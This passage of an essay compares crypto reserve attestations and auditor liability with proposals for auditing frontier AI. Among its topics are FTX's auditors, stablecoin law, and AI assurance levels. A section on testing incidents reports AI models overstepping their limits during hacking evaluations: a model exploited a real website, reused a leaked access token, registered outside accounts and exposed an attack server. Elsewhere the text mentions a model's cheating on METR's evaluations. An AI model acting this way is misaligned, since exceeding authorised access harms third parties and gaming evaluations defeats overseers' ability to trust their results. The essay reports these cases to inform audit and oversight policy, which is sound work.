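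The law also varies by state. New York requires some conduct that links the auditor to the reader, such as direct meetings. New Jersey's highest court adopted a broader rule in 1983, letting people sue if the auditor should have foreseen that the company would give them the report for business purposes.

### Public offerings

An accountant faces much greater liability when a client sells securities to the public. The client must file a registration statement, which describes the business and includes audited accounts. If the audited part contains a materially false statement, section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers of the securities sue the accountant, even if the accountant had never heard of them. The accountant can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing what it certified.

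Section 11 also applies to engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", if the company named them with their consent. The law limits damages to the buyers' losses and caps them at the size of the offering. Experts can therefore work out the most they could owe before signing, which removes most of Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability.

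Elsewhere in securities law, investors usually have to show fraud or something close to it, but a claim against an auditor can still survive a motion to dismiss. In December 2025 a federal judge let investors pursue such a claim against BDO USA, which had audited a company that was merging with a listed shell company, as the Auditor Liability Bulletin reported in *District of Delaware Denies BDO Motion to Dismiss Section 10(b) Claim* (2025).

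A reserve report on an exchange's website is not part of a registration statement, so section 11 doesn't cover it.

### How limited reports limit liability

An agreed-upon procedures report makes fewer claims that could be false than an opinion does. "We counted 1,000 crates" is false only if the firm miscounted, and the firm's disclaimer about its choice of steps makes it harder to argue that it should have opened the crates. If the report restricts who may rely on it, as Friedman's 2017 memo on Tether did, other readers will struggle to show that the firm meant to inform them.

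Mazars was more exposed to liability than Friedman, because the Binance report was public and its stated purpose was to reassure customers. A customer could argue that Mazars meant to inform people like them. Mazars could reply that millions of customers are not a limited group, and that leaving coins on an exchange is not a specific transaction whose size an accountant can estimate. No court has settled this. The customer would also have to find a false statement in the report, and even Mazars' critics mostly accepted its arithmetic.

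After PCAOB staff warned investors about reserve reports, the law firm DLA Piper advised accountants to protect themselves by stating the limits of their work, and any limits on the report's use, on the face of the report (*PCAOB staff warns investors (and auditors) about proof of crypto reserve reports*, 2023). This is sensible advice for accountants, but such terms also make their reports weaker evidence for depositors.

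Suppose an accounting firm charges $500,000 for an opinion that an exchange is solvent, and would owe $100 million if the opinion were wrong. Leaving aside its other costs, the firm makes money on average only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.5%. Depositors can therefore treat its willingness to sign as evidence that it thinks a mistake is unlikely. If contract terms and disclaimers cut the possible bill to $1 million, the firm makes money on average as long as the chance of a mistake is below 50%.

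In January 2023, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the PCAOB to close this gap by taking action against registered firms that did such work for crypto companies. They argued that the board's standards should apply even if the client was private. According to DLA Piper, PCAOB staff echoed their concerns but said the reports were outside the board's oversight authority.

### Does more liability produce better audits?

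The New Jersey court expected wider liability to make accounting firms adopt stricter standards and supervise staff more closely. Lucas doubted that it would, because when a company fails, its auditor is often the only defendant with money left and may have to pay even if it was careful.

He quoted a legal economist, Fischel, who measured the deterrent effect as the chance of liability after substandard work minus the chance after adequate work. Suppose a failed audit leads to a $50 million claim and careful work costs an extra $2 million:

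| | Courts recognize careful work | Courts judge mainly by hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careless auditor pays | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a careful auditor pays | 2% | 18% |
| Average saving from careful work | $9 million | $1 million |
| Average bill for a careful auditor | $1 million | $9 million |

If courts judge mainly by hindsight, careful work costs a firm more than it saves, and even a good firm expects to pay $9 million. It will therefore raise its fee or turn the client away. Lucas thought auditors might reduce their services in young industries, where many companies fail. He complained that nobody had produced data to support the New Jersey court's prediction, but he relied mostly on academic argument to support his own.

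Evidence from crypto partly supports him. Mazars stopped its reserve reports within weeks, and FTX had trouble finding anyone to audit its accounts. We can't tell how much of this was due to fear of lawsuits, since an accountant could also have refused FTX because its records were a mess. But when cautious firms stay away, a company desperate for an audit may end up with a firm that should have refused.

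### What happened to FTX's auditors

Armanino audited FTX US, the smaller, American exchange, and Prager Metis audited FTX Trading, the global one. Both approved the accounts for 2020 and 2021. These were full financial audits, not reserve reports.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) describes how FTX came to hire Prager Metis. FTX had approached other firms without success before Bankman-Fried met a Prager Metis partner in January 2021. The partner's colleagues warned that FTX was a high-risk client with almost no financial reporting, and that their firm had too little experience of crypto exchanges. He went ahead anyway, conceding that staffing would be "somewhat on the fly". According to the SEC, he believed that customers' dollars went directly "into the blockchain".

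FTX customers were wiring their dollars to bank accounts belonging to Alameda, Bankman-Fried's hedge fund. Prager Metis had documents that showed this, but its audit plan did not cover whether Alameda kept customers' money separate from its own. During 2021 the amount Alameda owed FTX rose from nothing to $1.2 billion, about 44% of FTX's total assets. For this figure, the auditors relied on an explanation from FTX's management and a confirmation signed by Bankman-Fried on Alameda's behalf. They did not properly examine two transfers of $400 million each to an Alameda account that was used to misappropriate customers' money.

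The SEC alleged that Prager Metis falsely claimed in its audit reports to have followed generally accepted auditing standards, a charge that didn't require proof that the firm knew of the fraud. In September 2024 Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to a $745,000 penalty, an outside review of its procedures and restrictions on taking new audit clients (SEC, 2024). The firm told Accounting Today that it was a victim of "collusive fraud by management at FTX" (*Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations*). That may be true, but an auditor should not accept a billion-dollar debt on the word of someone who controls both the lender and the borrower.

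Prager Metis and its Californian affiliate settled a second case at the same time, for about $1.2 million. Between 2017 and 2020 they had put indemnification clauses into contracts for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations. Under such a clause, the client promises to cover some of the auditor's losses if someone sues. The auditor then has less to fear from careless work and more reason to stay on good terms with the client. The SEC alleged that the firms were therefore not independent. The clauses predate the FTX contract, so this case was not about FTX.

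FTX customers sued both auditors. In *Defendants Armanino LLP and Prager Metis CPAs, LLC's Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2023), the firms relied heavily on the California decision to ask the court to throw out the claims. They argued that the audit reports were private documents for the FTX companies' directors and shareholders, and that no customer claimed to have read one. They also argued that messages of support on social media, such as "Let's go buddy", were not statements of fact about anyone's accounts.

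This was the defendants' argument, not a ruling, but the weakness in the customers' case is real. Bankman-Fried told the public that FTX had completed an audit, and that probably reassured many customers. Under the narrower rules, customers who only heard that an audit existed have little basis for suing the auditor.

Some of FTX's shareholders may have had a better claim. The SEC says a member of the Prager Metis team spoke to at least one prospective investor about the audit while it was under way. That resembles the direct contact that New York courts look for, though no court has ruled on it.

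In May 2026 Prager Metis agreed to pay FTX customers $11.75 million, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026). The deal needs the approval of a federal judge in Miami, and Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026) reported that the parties had asked him for preliminary approval. Some customers objected. The matter was still open on 6 August, when the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* sent the same judge a separate suit against eleven people who allegedly worked for Prager Metis. The settlements The Block describes do not include Armanino, so the status of the claims against that firm is unclear.

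FTX reported more than 1.2 million users at its peak, so $11.75 million comes to less than $10 each, before lawyers' fees. Bankman-Fried stole roughly $8 billion. The bankruptcy estate has returned over $5 billion to creditors, and customers have received far more from it than they are likely to get from the auditor.

### Could anyone sue an AI evaluator?

Public information about AI evaluators' contracts mostly covers access, confidentiality and publication. It includes much less about who would pay if an evaluation proved wrong.

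The AI company could sue an evaluator for breach of contract, most clearly for revealing confidential information. OpenAI's terms for pre-release testers treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. Evaluators therefore have a legal reason to say less, because publishing too much would breach the contract, while overlooking a danger may not.

A business that lost money because it trusted a published evaluation would probably lose a claim under section 552, because anyone can read the report and use it for any purpose, much like an ordinary annual audit. The evaluator would face a greater risk of liability if it wrote for a particular reader, such as an insurer deciding whether to cover an AI company. Disclaimers like the one METR attached to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would also help the evaluator, because they make it harder to argue that relying on the report was reasonable.

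AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the auditing standards at issue in the Prager Metis case. When accountants claim to have followed those standards, a court can check their work against them. Someone suing an AI evaluator would first have to establish what a competent evaluation looks like, probably through conflicting expert testimony. Common standards would help competent evaluators defend themselves and would also make it easier to sue those who do poor work.

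The rules may protect evaluators less if someone is physically hurt. In an opinion excerpted in *B. Economic Harm*, a text on a Harvard website, a court applied ordinary negligence rules to physical injuries caused by a professional's carelessness and applied special limits only to financial losses. If an evaluator carelessly reports that a model can't help anyone make a poison, and a customer then uses the model to make one, the victims could argue that the limits in the accounting cases don't apply to them.

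People injured through misuse of an AI model would still have to connect their injuries to the evaluator's report. Lucas describes a 1987 Mississippi case in which an auditor escaped liability because the loss resulted from a crime committed after the audit. An evaluator would surely make the same argument, since the AI company decided to release the model and a criminal chose to misuse it.

Victims would also have less reason to pursue the evaluator than FTX's customers had to pursue its auditors. FTX was bankrupt, while a large AI company could probably still pay, so most victims would sue the company first. But even a successful defense could be ruinously expensive for a small nonprofit evaluator. Some AI bills include liability shields.

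### When the test itself does damage

Evaluators can also cause harm directly. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents at two organizations that were testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards.

Irregular, a security company, had told the models to break into a simulated network and said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model exploited the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. It also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular paused the tests, and the affected parties were informed.

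The other incident was at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the open internet. It later identified 19 events outside the intended limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and it also registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work. The institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

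The owner of the hacked website has a simpler claim than a disappointed reader of a report. The owner didn't rely on anything Irregular wrote, and one website owner is not an "indeterminate class". A court would probably ask whether Irregular took reasonable care to isolate the test, though it might hesitate to find Irregular liable if the only harm was financial. The owner could also blame OpenAI for supplying a model with reduced safeguards without making sure the test environment was secure. OpenAI attributed the incident to Irregular's configuration error, but promised to review how it agrees with its testers on isolation, monitoring and credentials. No court has decided how to divide responsibility in such a case.

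### When the company exaggerates

A company that overstates a limited report can become liable even if the examiner avoided liability. DLA Piper warned crypto exchanges that inaccurate claims about reserve reports could lead to government enforcement and private lawsuits. Regulators took enforcement action over such claims against the issuers of Tether and TrueUSD.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the most obvious US enforcer for AI companies. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which generally means claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If an evaluator tested only an early version of a model for one kind of risk, and the company advertises that "independent auditors confirmed our model is safe", the advertisement could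 be deceptive even if the evaluator's report is accurate.

The company might reply that "safe" is too vague to be a factual claim, or that customers choose a chatbot for its abilities and price. A specific falsehood would be harder to defend, such as a claim that evaluators had tested the final safeguards. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. FTX's customers sued under Florida's and California's laws, and the auditors replied that customers had to show they had seen and relied on a false statement.

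An AI company faces stricter liability once it goes public. If its registration statement contains a material falsehood about an outside evaluation, section 11 makes the company liable to buyers of its shares even if it was careful. Phrasing the claim as an opinion may not protect the company, because under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an honest opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, "We believe outside evaluations support our safety claims" could be misleading if the company didn't mention that the evaluators had been unable to test its main safeguards.

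The evaluator could also be liable if the company named it as an expert with its consent. No court appears to have decided whether evaluating AI is a profession that "gives authority" to a statement under section 11. If it is, the evaluator would have to prove that it had investigated reasonably, which would be difficult if the company had restricted its access. A nonprofit could not cover investors' losses in a multibillion-dollar offering, so it would be wise to refuse consent. The company might then have to leave the evaluation out of the registration statement, or present the findings as its own and take sole responsibility for them.

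## What has replaced voluntary reserve attestations, and does it work better?

Regulators usually act against false claims only after people have relied on those claims. The SEC filed its complaint about TrueUSD almost four years after the first report it alleged was misleading. Newer laws set the terms of reserve reports in advance, but mainly for stablecoin issuers. Exchanges in the United States can still mostly decide whether to publish a report.

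### What the GENIUS Act requires

The main US law is the *GENIUS Act*, enacted on 18 July 2025. Its duties become binding on 18 January 2027, when only approved issuers may begin or continue to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. From July 2028, exchanges may sell Americans only stablecoins from those issuers or from foreign issuers that meet separate conditions.

An issuer must hold reserves worth at least as much as its tokens. Only a few kinds of asset count:

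- cash, money at a Federal Reserve bank, and bank deposits that the issuer can withdraw at any time
- US Treasury securities with no more than 93 days left to run
- certain overnight loans backed by Treasury securities
- money market funds that hold only the assets above
- similarly liquid government assets that the regulator approves

With narrow exceptions, the issuer can't pledge or reuse these assets. Every month it must publish the number of tokens and the amount, make-up and location of the reserves. A registered accounting firm examines the figures, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify them to the regulator. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offence is willful, the same criminal penalties as for falsely certifying a public company's accounts.

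The word "examined" should make a large difference, because an examination ends in a positive opinion, and Mazars gave no such opinion on Binance. Readers won't see this difference from the name, though, because people commonly call this type of monthly report a "proof of reserves", as the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit in Action* notes.

Only the largest issuers, those with more than $50 billion of stablecoins, must also submit audited annual financial statements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). TrueUSD had about $1.5 billion of tokens when its money was going into the offshore fund, so it would not have needed an annual audit.

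The list of permitted assets would have helped more in that case. Whether TrueUSD's investments were "highly liquid" was a matter of judgement, but under the Act an accountant only has to check whether a commodity finance fund is on the list, and it isn't. Tether's 2018 transfers to Bitfinex would also have failed, because the Act doesn't allow an issuer to count a credit at a Panamanian payment processor as a reserve or to lend to a sister company.

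Regulators missed the Act's one-year deadline for writing the detailed rules, PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* reported. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final rule in October 2026. The rule takes effect on the same day as the Act and covers reserves, redemption, audits and supervision, but leaves money laundering to a separate rule (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026)). The OCC's February draft would have required issuers to publish the accounting firm's report as well as their own, and OCC staff to examine most issuers at least once a year, according to *GENIUS Act*, a summary by the law firm Dechert. Other agencies were further behind. In May the Federal Reserve had not yet proposed its rule for the banks it supervises, the law firm Cahill noted.

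### How the European rules compare

The European Union acted earlier. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since 30 June 2024. Only a bank or a licensed e-money institution may issue a token tied to a single currency, and holders can redeem it at face value at any time. The issuer must put at least 30% of the money it receives into bank deposits and the rest into safe, liquid assets in the same currency.

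MiCA requires issuers to have their reserves independently audited every six months if their tokens are tied to several currencies or to other assets, or are single-currency tokens that regulators classify as significant. The issuer must give its supervisor the result within six weeks and normally publish it within two weeks after that, so it can't keep a bad result to itself.

| Gap | GENIUS Act | MiCA |
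|---|---|---|
| 1. Only part of what the company owes | Bans most pledging of reserves; the largest issuers need fully audited accounts | Protects reserves from the issuer's other creditors |
| 2. One moment | A report every month | A reserve audit every six months for some issuers |
| 3. One company or kind of asset | The largest issuers must disclose dealings with related companies | Some issuers must disclose conflicts of interest |
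| 4. Facts from the client | A fixed list of assets, an examination, and criminal penalties for executives | Limits on assets, and an independent audit for some issuers |
| 5. Untested controls | Regulators set risk-management rules | Regulators set governance rules |
| 6. Exaggerated advertising | Issuers can't suggest that the US government guarantees the token | Marketing must be fair, clear and not misleading |

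Under either law, an issuer could still borrow money briefly to hide a shortfall, because it knows when the month ends, just as Tether knew the date of its 2017 check. But it would have to do so every month, and holding too little in reserve between month-ends would itself be illegal.

Permitted assets can also be risky. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the reserves behind the stablecoin USDC. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents, although its issuer, Circle, had described the reserves correctly. Both laws still allow bank deposits, and MiCA requires them.

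The GENIUS Act is weakest on controls (gap 5). Regulators will write rules on risk management, but the Act doesn't require an accountant to report each year on whether an issuer's controls work. A second bill, the CLARITY Act, would have added that requirement, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Enacted*.

The examiner is also supervised less closely than its PCAOB registration might imply. The GENIUS Act does not extend the PCAOB's inspections to private stablecoin issuers, so a registered firm could do a careless monthly examination without a PCAOB inspector ever reviewing it. The issuer's regulator might notice, but it mainly supervises the issuer.

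### Exchanges still mostly volunteer

The CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about exchanges and the wider crypto market, would give exchanges federal rules on holding customers' assets. It failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026 (NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026)). The vote was 49 to 50, and the bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026)). Senator Cynthia Lummis accused its opponents of rejecting consumer protection, although the Senate never voted separately on the custody rules.

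State rules have partly replaced voluntary attestations. Since 2023 Texas has required larger licensed exchanges to file an annual report, with an auditor's attestation, on customers' assets and what the exchange owes customers. But no federal law requires an exchange to publish a proof of reserves.

Under MiCA, exchanges in the EU don't have to publish a reserve report, but they must keep customers' coins separate from their own and may not use them for their own account. FTX did use its customers' coins this way. These rules address that danger more directly than a report would, but customers have to trust the national supervisor to notice if an exchange breaks them.

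### Tether finally gets an audit

In March 2026 Tether announced that it had hired a Big Four accounting firm for its long-promised first full audit (Garcia, *Tether announces it has brought on a Big Four firm to conduct* (2026)). On 13 August it announced that KPMG had given an unqualified opinion (one without reservations) on the 2025 accounts of its issuing company in El Salvador. KPMG confirmed the opinion by email and declined further comment, citing client confidentiality (*Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026)).

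KPMG tested Tether's transactions, systems, valuations and ownership records, Pratt reported, and its staff spent weeks handling gold bars in a Swiss vault, where Tether keeps around 150 tons of bullion, according to Roberts (2026). This went far beyond comparing a bank balance with a number of tokens. On 31 December 2025 Tether had about $180 billion of its main token in circulation, and its reserves exceeded its liabilities by $6.814 billion.

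The accounting firm BDO had already attested to Tether's reserves for the same date, and Tether had put the surplus at $6.3 billion based on that report. The audited figure is higher by about 0.3% of the tokens in circulation. The attestation therefore doesn't seem to have hidden a shortfall, at least on that day, but customers had to wait more than seven months for an audit to support it.

The public still can't read Tether's first full audit, because the company has published neither the accounts nor KPMG's opinion letter, according to The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*. The notes to audited accounts normally describe dealings with related companies, and Tether's trouble began with such dealings in 2018. KPMG also followed the AICPA's standards, which are normal for private companies, rather than the PCAOB standards that the GENIUS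 Act sets for large licensed issuers. Tether's reserves include gold, which the Act doesn't permit, so the audit doesn't show that its main token would qualify.

No law required Tether to get this audit. It had been trying to raise up to $20 billion, and some potential investors refused because it had no audit. Ordinary token holders had complained about the lack of an audit since 2017 with little effect, and voluntary assurance improved only when investors who could withhold billions of dollars asked for it.

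### Does supervision make audits better?

Enron shows how a compulsory audit can fail when nobody independent supervises the auditor. The company moved debts and losses into partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and in November 2001 it had to cut its past profits by $586 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for Enron. Accounting firms at the time reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favorable review around the time Enron collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

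There is reasonable evidence that the PCAOB's inspections helped. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left had worse records than those that stayed. Their former clients were also more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor, meaning the auditor doubted the company would survive the coming year. But the Act changed many rules at once, so inspections may not explain all of the improvement.

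*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) makes a better comparison, between foreign auditors who could expect a PCAOB inspection and those who could not. Both groups audited companies listed in the United States under the same standards, but some governments, including China's, kept inspectors out. Before inspections began, the groups looked similar. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, but because the groups looked similar beforehand, inspection is the most plausible cause.

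Inspectors still find plenty wrong. In a "Part I.A" deficiency, they conclude that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the Big Four:

| Year of inspection | Audits with a deficiency |
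|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Across all the firms inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. KPMG, Tether's auditor, had the highest rate of the Big Four in 2025, at 13%. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, and an auditor can reach the right conclusion on too little evidence, so these rates don't measure the share of companies whose accounts were wrong.

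The fall to 8% is hard to interpret. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reported the board's view that audits had improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calculated that an improvement this large would happen by chance once in 14,000 times, and argued that auditors, inspection methods or the regulator's attitude must have changed.

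The regulator concluded 28 enforcement cases over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The next chair took office in February 2026 and has since set out plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Some of the improvement is probably real, since the rate had already fallen in 2024 under the stricter leadership. But a regulator that looks less hard will also find fewer problems, and the published rate doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to that.

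### Fraud can survive a supervised audit

The law required Wirecard, a German payments company, to be audited, and a public regulator oversaw its auditor, EY. EY approved the company's accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 it emerged that €1.9 billion Wirecard claimed to hold in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist, and the company filed for insolvency within days.

The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion supposedly held there, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Even the law firm that reviewed Tether in 2018 had written to Tether's banks. EY said it had faced an elaborate fraud, and people had indeed forged bank documents to deceive it. In 2023, after Wirecard's shareholders had lost almost all their investment, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two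 years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

Auditors are rarely the first to expose a fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of them, compared with 17% for employees. These figures understate what auditors achieve, because the sample excludes frauds that audits deterred. The findings still suggest that a company determined to deceive its auditor has a good chance of succeeding for a while.

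The new stablecoin rules are therefore a limited improvement on voluntary reports. An issuer can no longer choose what counts as a reserve, skip reporting in a bad month or hire an unlicensed examiner, and its executives risk prison if they lie. But a full audit can still be done poorly, as FTX's case shows, and even a good one may miss a forged document.

Monthly repetition may look like an answer. If each examination had a 20% chance of catching a particular fraud, and the results were independent, the chance of catching it within a year would be:

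**1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 93%**

But the results of repeated checks wouldn't be independent. A forged bank letter that satisfies an accountant in January will probably satisfy the same accountant in February if the steps haven't changed. The chance of detection rises much faster if somebody varies the procedures, changes the examiner or asks the bank directly.

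## Which faults would the proposed AI audit regimes correct?

The new stablecoin laws define what counts as a reserve and who may examine it. AI companies have no comparable rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for some. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect more work if companies adopted the proposal, though listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

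### What would count as an audit

The proposal defines an audit as a rigorous review by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Testing a model with only the access a customer has would therefore not be an audit.

Eight principles fill in the definition:

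1. **Risks.** Audits cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
2. **Organization.** The auditor looks at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.
3. **Assurance.** Each report states how much confidence it gives.
4. **Access.** Auditors see enough to reach a conclusion, under controls that protect secrets.
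5. **Monitoring.** Findings lapse when the facts behind them change.
6. **Independence.** Auditors are experts with no stake in the company.
7. **Rigor.** Auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods and can widen the scope.
8. **Clarity.** Reports give their scope, conclusions, reasoning and limits in a standard form.

The second principle addresses what the paper calls an abstraction error, where an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. This commonly happens in four ways. An auditor may examine the flagship model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The company may change the filters or tools around a model after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when an agent chains several harmless-looking steps into an attack. A company may guard its public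 product well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without its safeguards.

Tether's law firm made the first kind of error when it examined Tether but not its sister company, Bitfinex. An auditor following these principles would at least have had to ask about Bitfinex.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show readers how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' own rough estimates.

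| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What it takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some inner workings of key systems, records of decisions and incidents, and staff in several departments | That the parts it sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
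| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of facilities | Very little, mainly that no unknown method of cheating exists | Several million dollars a year |

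At AAL-1, the auditor might write that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This has the same weakness as the accountant's similar statement that nothing has come to light. The auditor would miss abilities that take skill to draw out and any gap between the company's documents and what its staff do.

An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model it examined is the one customers use. It could then report that the company had followed its release procedure for a particular model. It should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret training run.

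AAL-3 is also meant to catch most concealment, partly through compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 million hours of work in a quarter, and the auditor can match 97 million hours to known projects. A hidden training run can have used at most the remaining 3 million. The customer list behind a proof of reserves has no such outside total, so an exchange can leave out a debt without the sum looking wrong. Compute accounting is still technically difficult, and below AAL-3 the auditor has to rely on the company's own account of how it used its chips.

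Under AAL-4, auditors would assume that a powerful company is trying hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would verify the hardware, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain.

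They expected AAL-2 to become possible in early to mid-2026. The assessments that OpenAI announced in November have some of AAL-2's features. Apollo's team will stay for four months and can see training records, which goes beyond AAL-1. But Apollo can talk freely only to approved employees and is studying one kind of risk. AAL-2 calls for interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, and a broader view of the company's practices.

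The levels would make reports easier to compare, but calling the lowest one, AAL-1, an audit is misleading. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. A company could truthfully announce that it had "passed an independent audit" after a three-week test in which the auditor believed most of what it was told. Binance made a similar exaggeration, but only by misusing the word "audit." Reserving the term for AAL-2 and above would reduce the problem.

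### Who would audit the company, and who would audit the auditor?

The proposal would make AI auditing a profession, roughly like accounting. An accreditation program would certify basic competence, with extra endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. A lead auditor would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole report.

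A nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB would then oversee the auditors. It would set standards, subject to final government approval. It would also inspect audits and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reach the same conclusion. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted cheating, which suggests that honest auditors could differ a lot, and repeat audits would show how often they do.

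Having an overseer check auditors' work is probably the most valuable remedy in the proposal. Foreign auditors who became open to PCAOB inspection reported more problems than those who did not, and in Gujarat the back-checks were part of a package that made auditors far more truthful. But the overseer would need a law, and Brundage and colleagues expect passing one to take time. Until then, they suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund public reviews of audit quality.

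Payment is harder to fix. The paper lists several possible sources of money other than the audited company:

- insurers
- a pool run by a regulator
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes work
- a levy on the whole industry

Insurers look promising as funders of audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that will pay out at most $500 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it might pay for too little auditing of the worst dangers. A regulator's pool or a levy avoids that problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular funding model but wanted progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic has since said it would prefer pooled or government funding, although it still pays Accenture directly.

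They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten its independence. An auditor with n clients that pay equal fees gets a share of 1/n from each:

**1/n ≤ 15% requires n ≥ 7, and 1/n ≤ 10% requires n ≥ 10**

Only six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor whose only clients were those six would still get about 17% of its income from each. The paper suggests either setting a higher limit for AI or using auditors that also have other kinds of clients.

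A larger weakness is that the proposal doesn't require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor until AAL-3, which isn't yet feasible. At AAL-2, the company could still pick and pay its auditor, subject to disclosure, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between the two. These rules would help, but they would leave in place two of the arrangements that the Gujarat experiment changed.

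### Protection for auditors who do careful work

Auditors are usually much smaller than AI companies, and one lawsuit could ruin them. A company might sue, for instance, because an honest report lowered its share price. Fear of lawsuits may lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. Researchers who test a model without the company's invitation also risk having their accounts suspended for breaking its terms of use.

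Brundage and colleagues therefore propose safe harbors, which would legally protect auditors and researchers who test in good faith under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly, and do not misuse or take sensitive information. If sued, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Companies could provide part of this protection immediately by promising not to retaliate against such testing.

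A safe harbor for AI auditors needs conditions, because an unconditional one would protect careless auditors, much as indemnification clauses protected Prager Metis. A conditional one would work more like the section 11 defense for accountants who can prove that they investigated reasonably. AI auditors can't easily prove that until someone has written down what a reasonable investigation involves, so the standards have to come before the safe harbor.

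### Findings that expire

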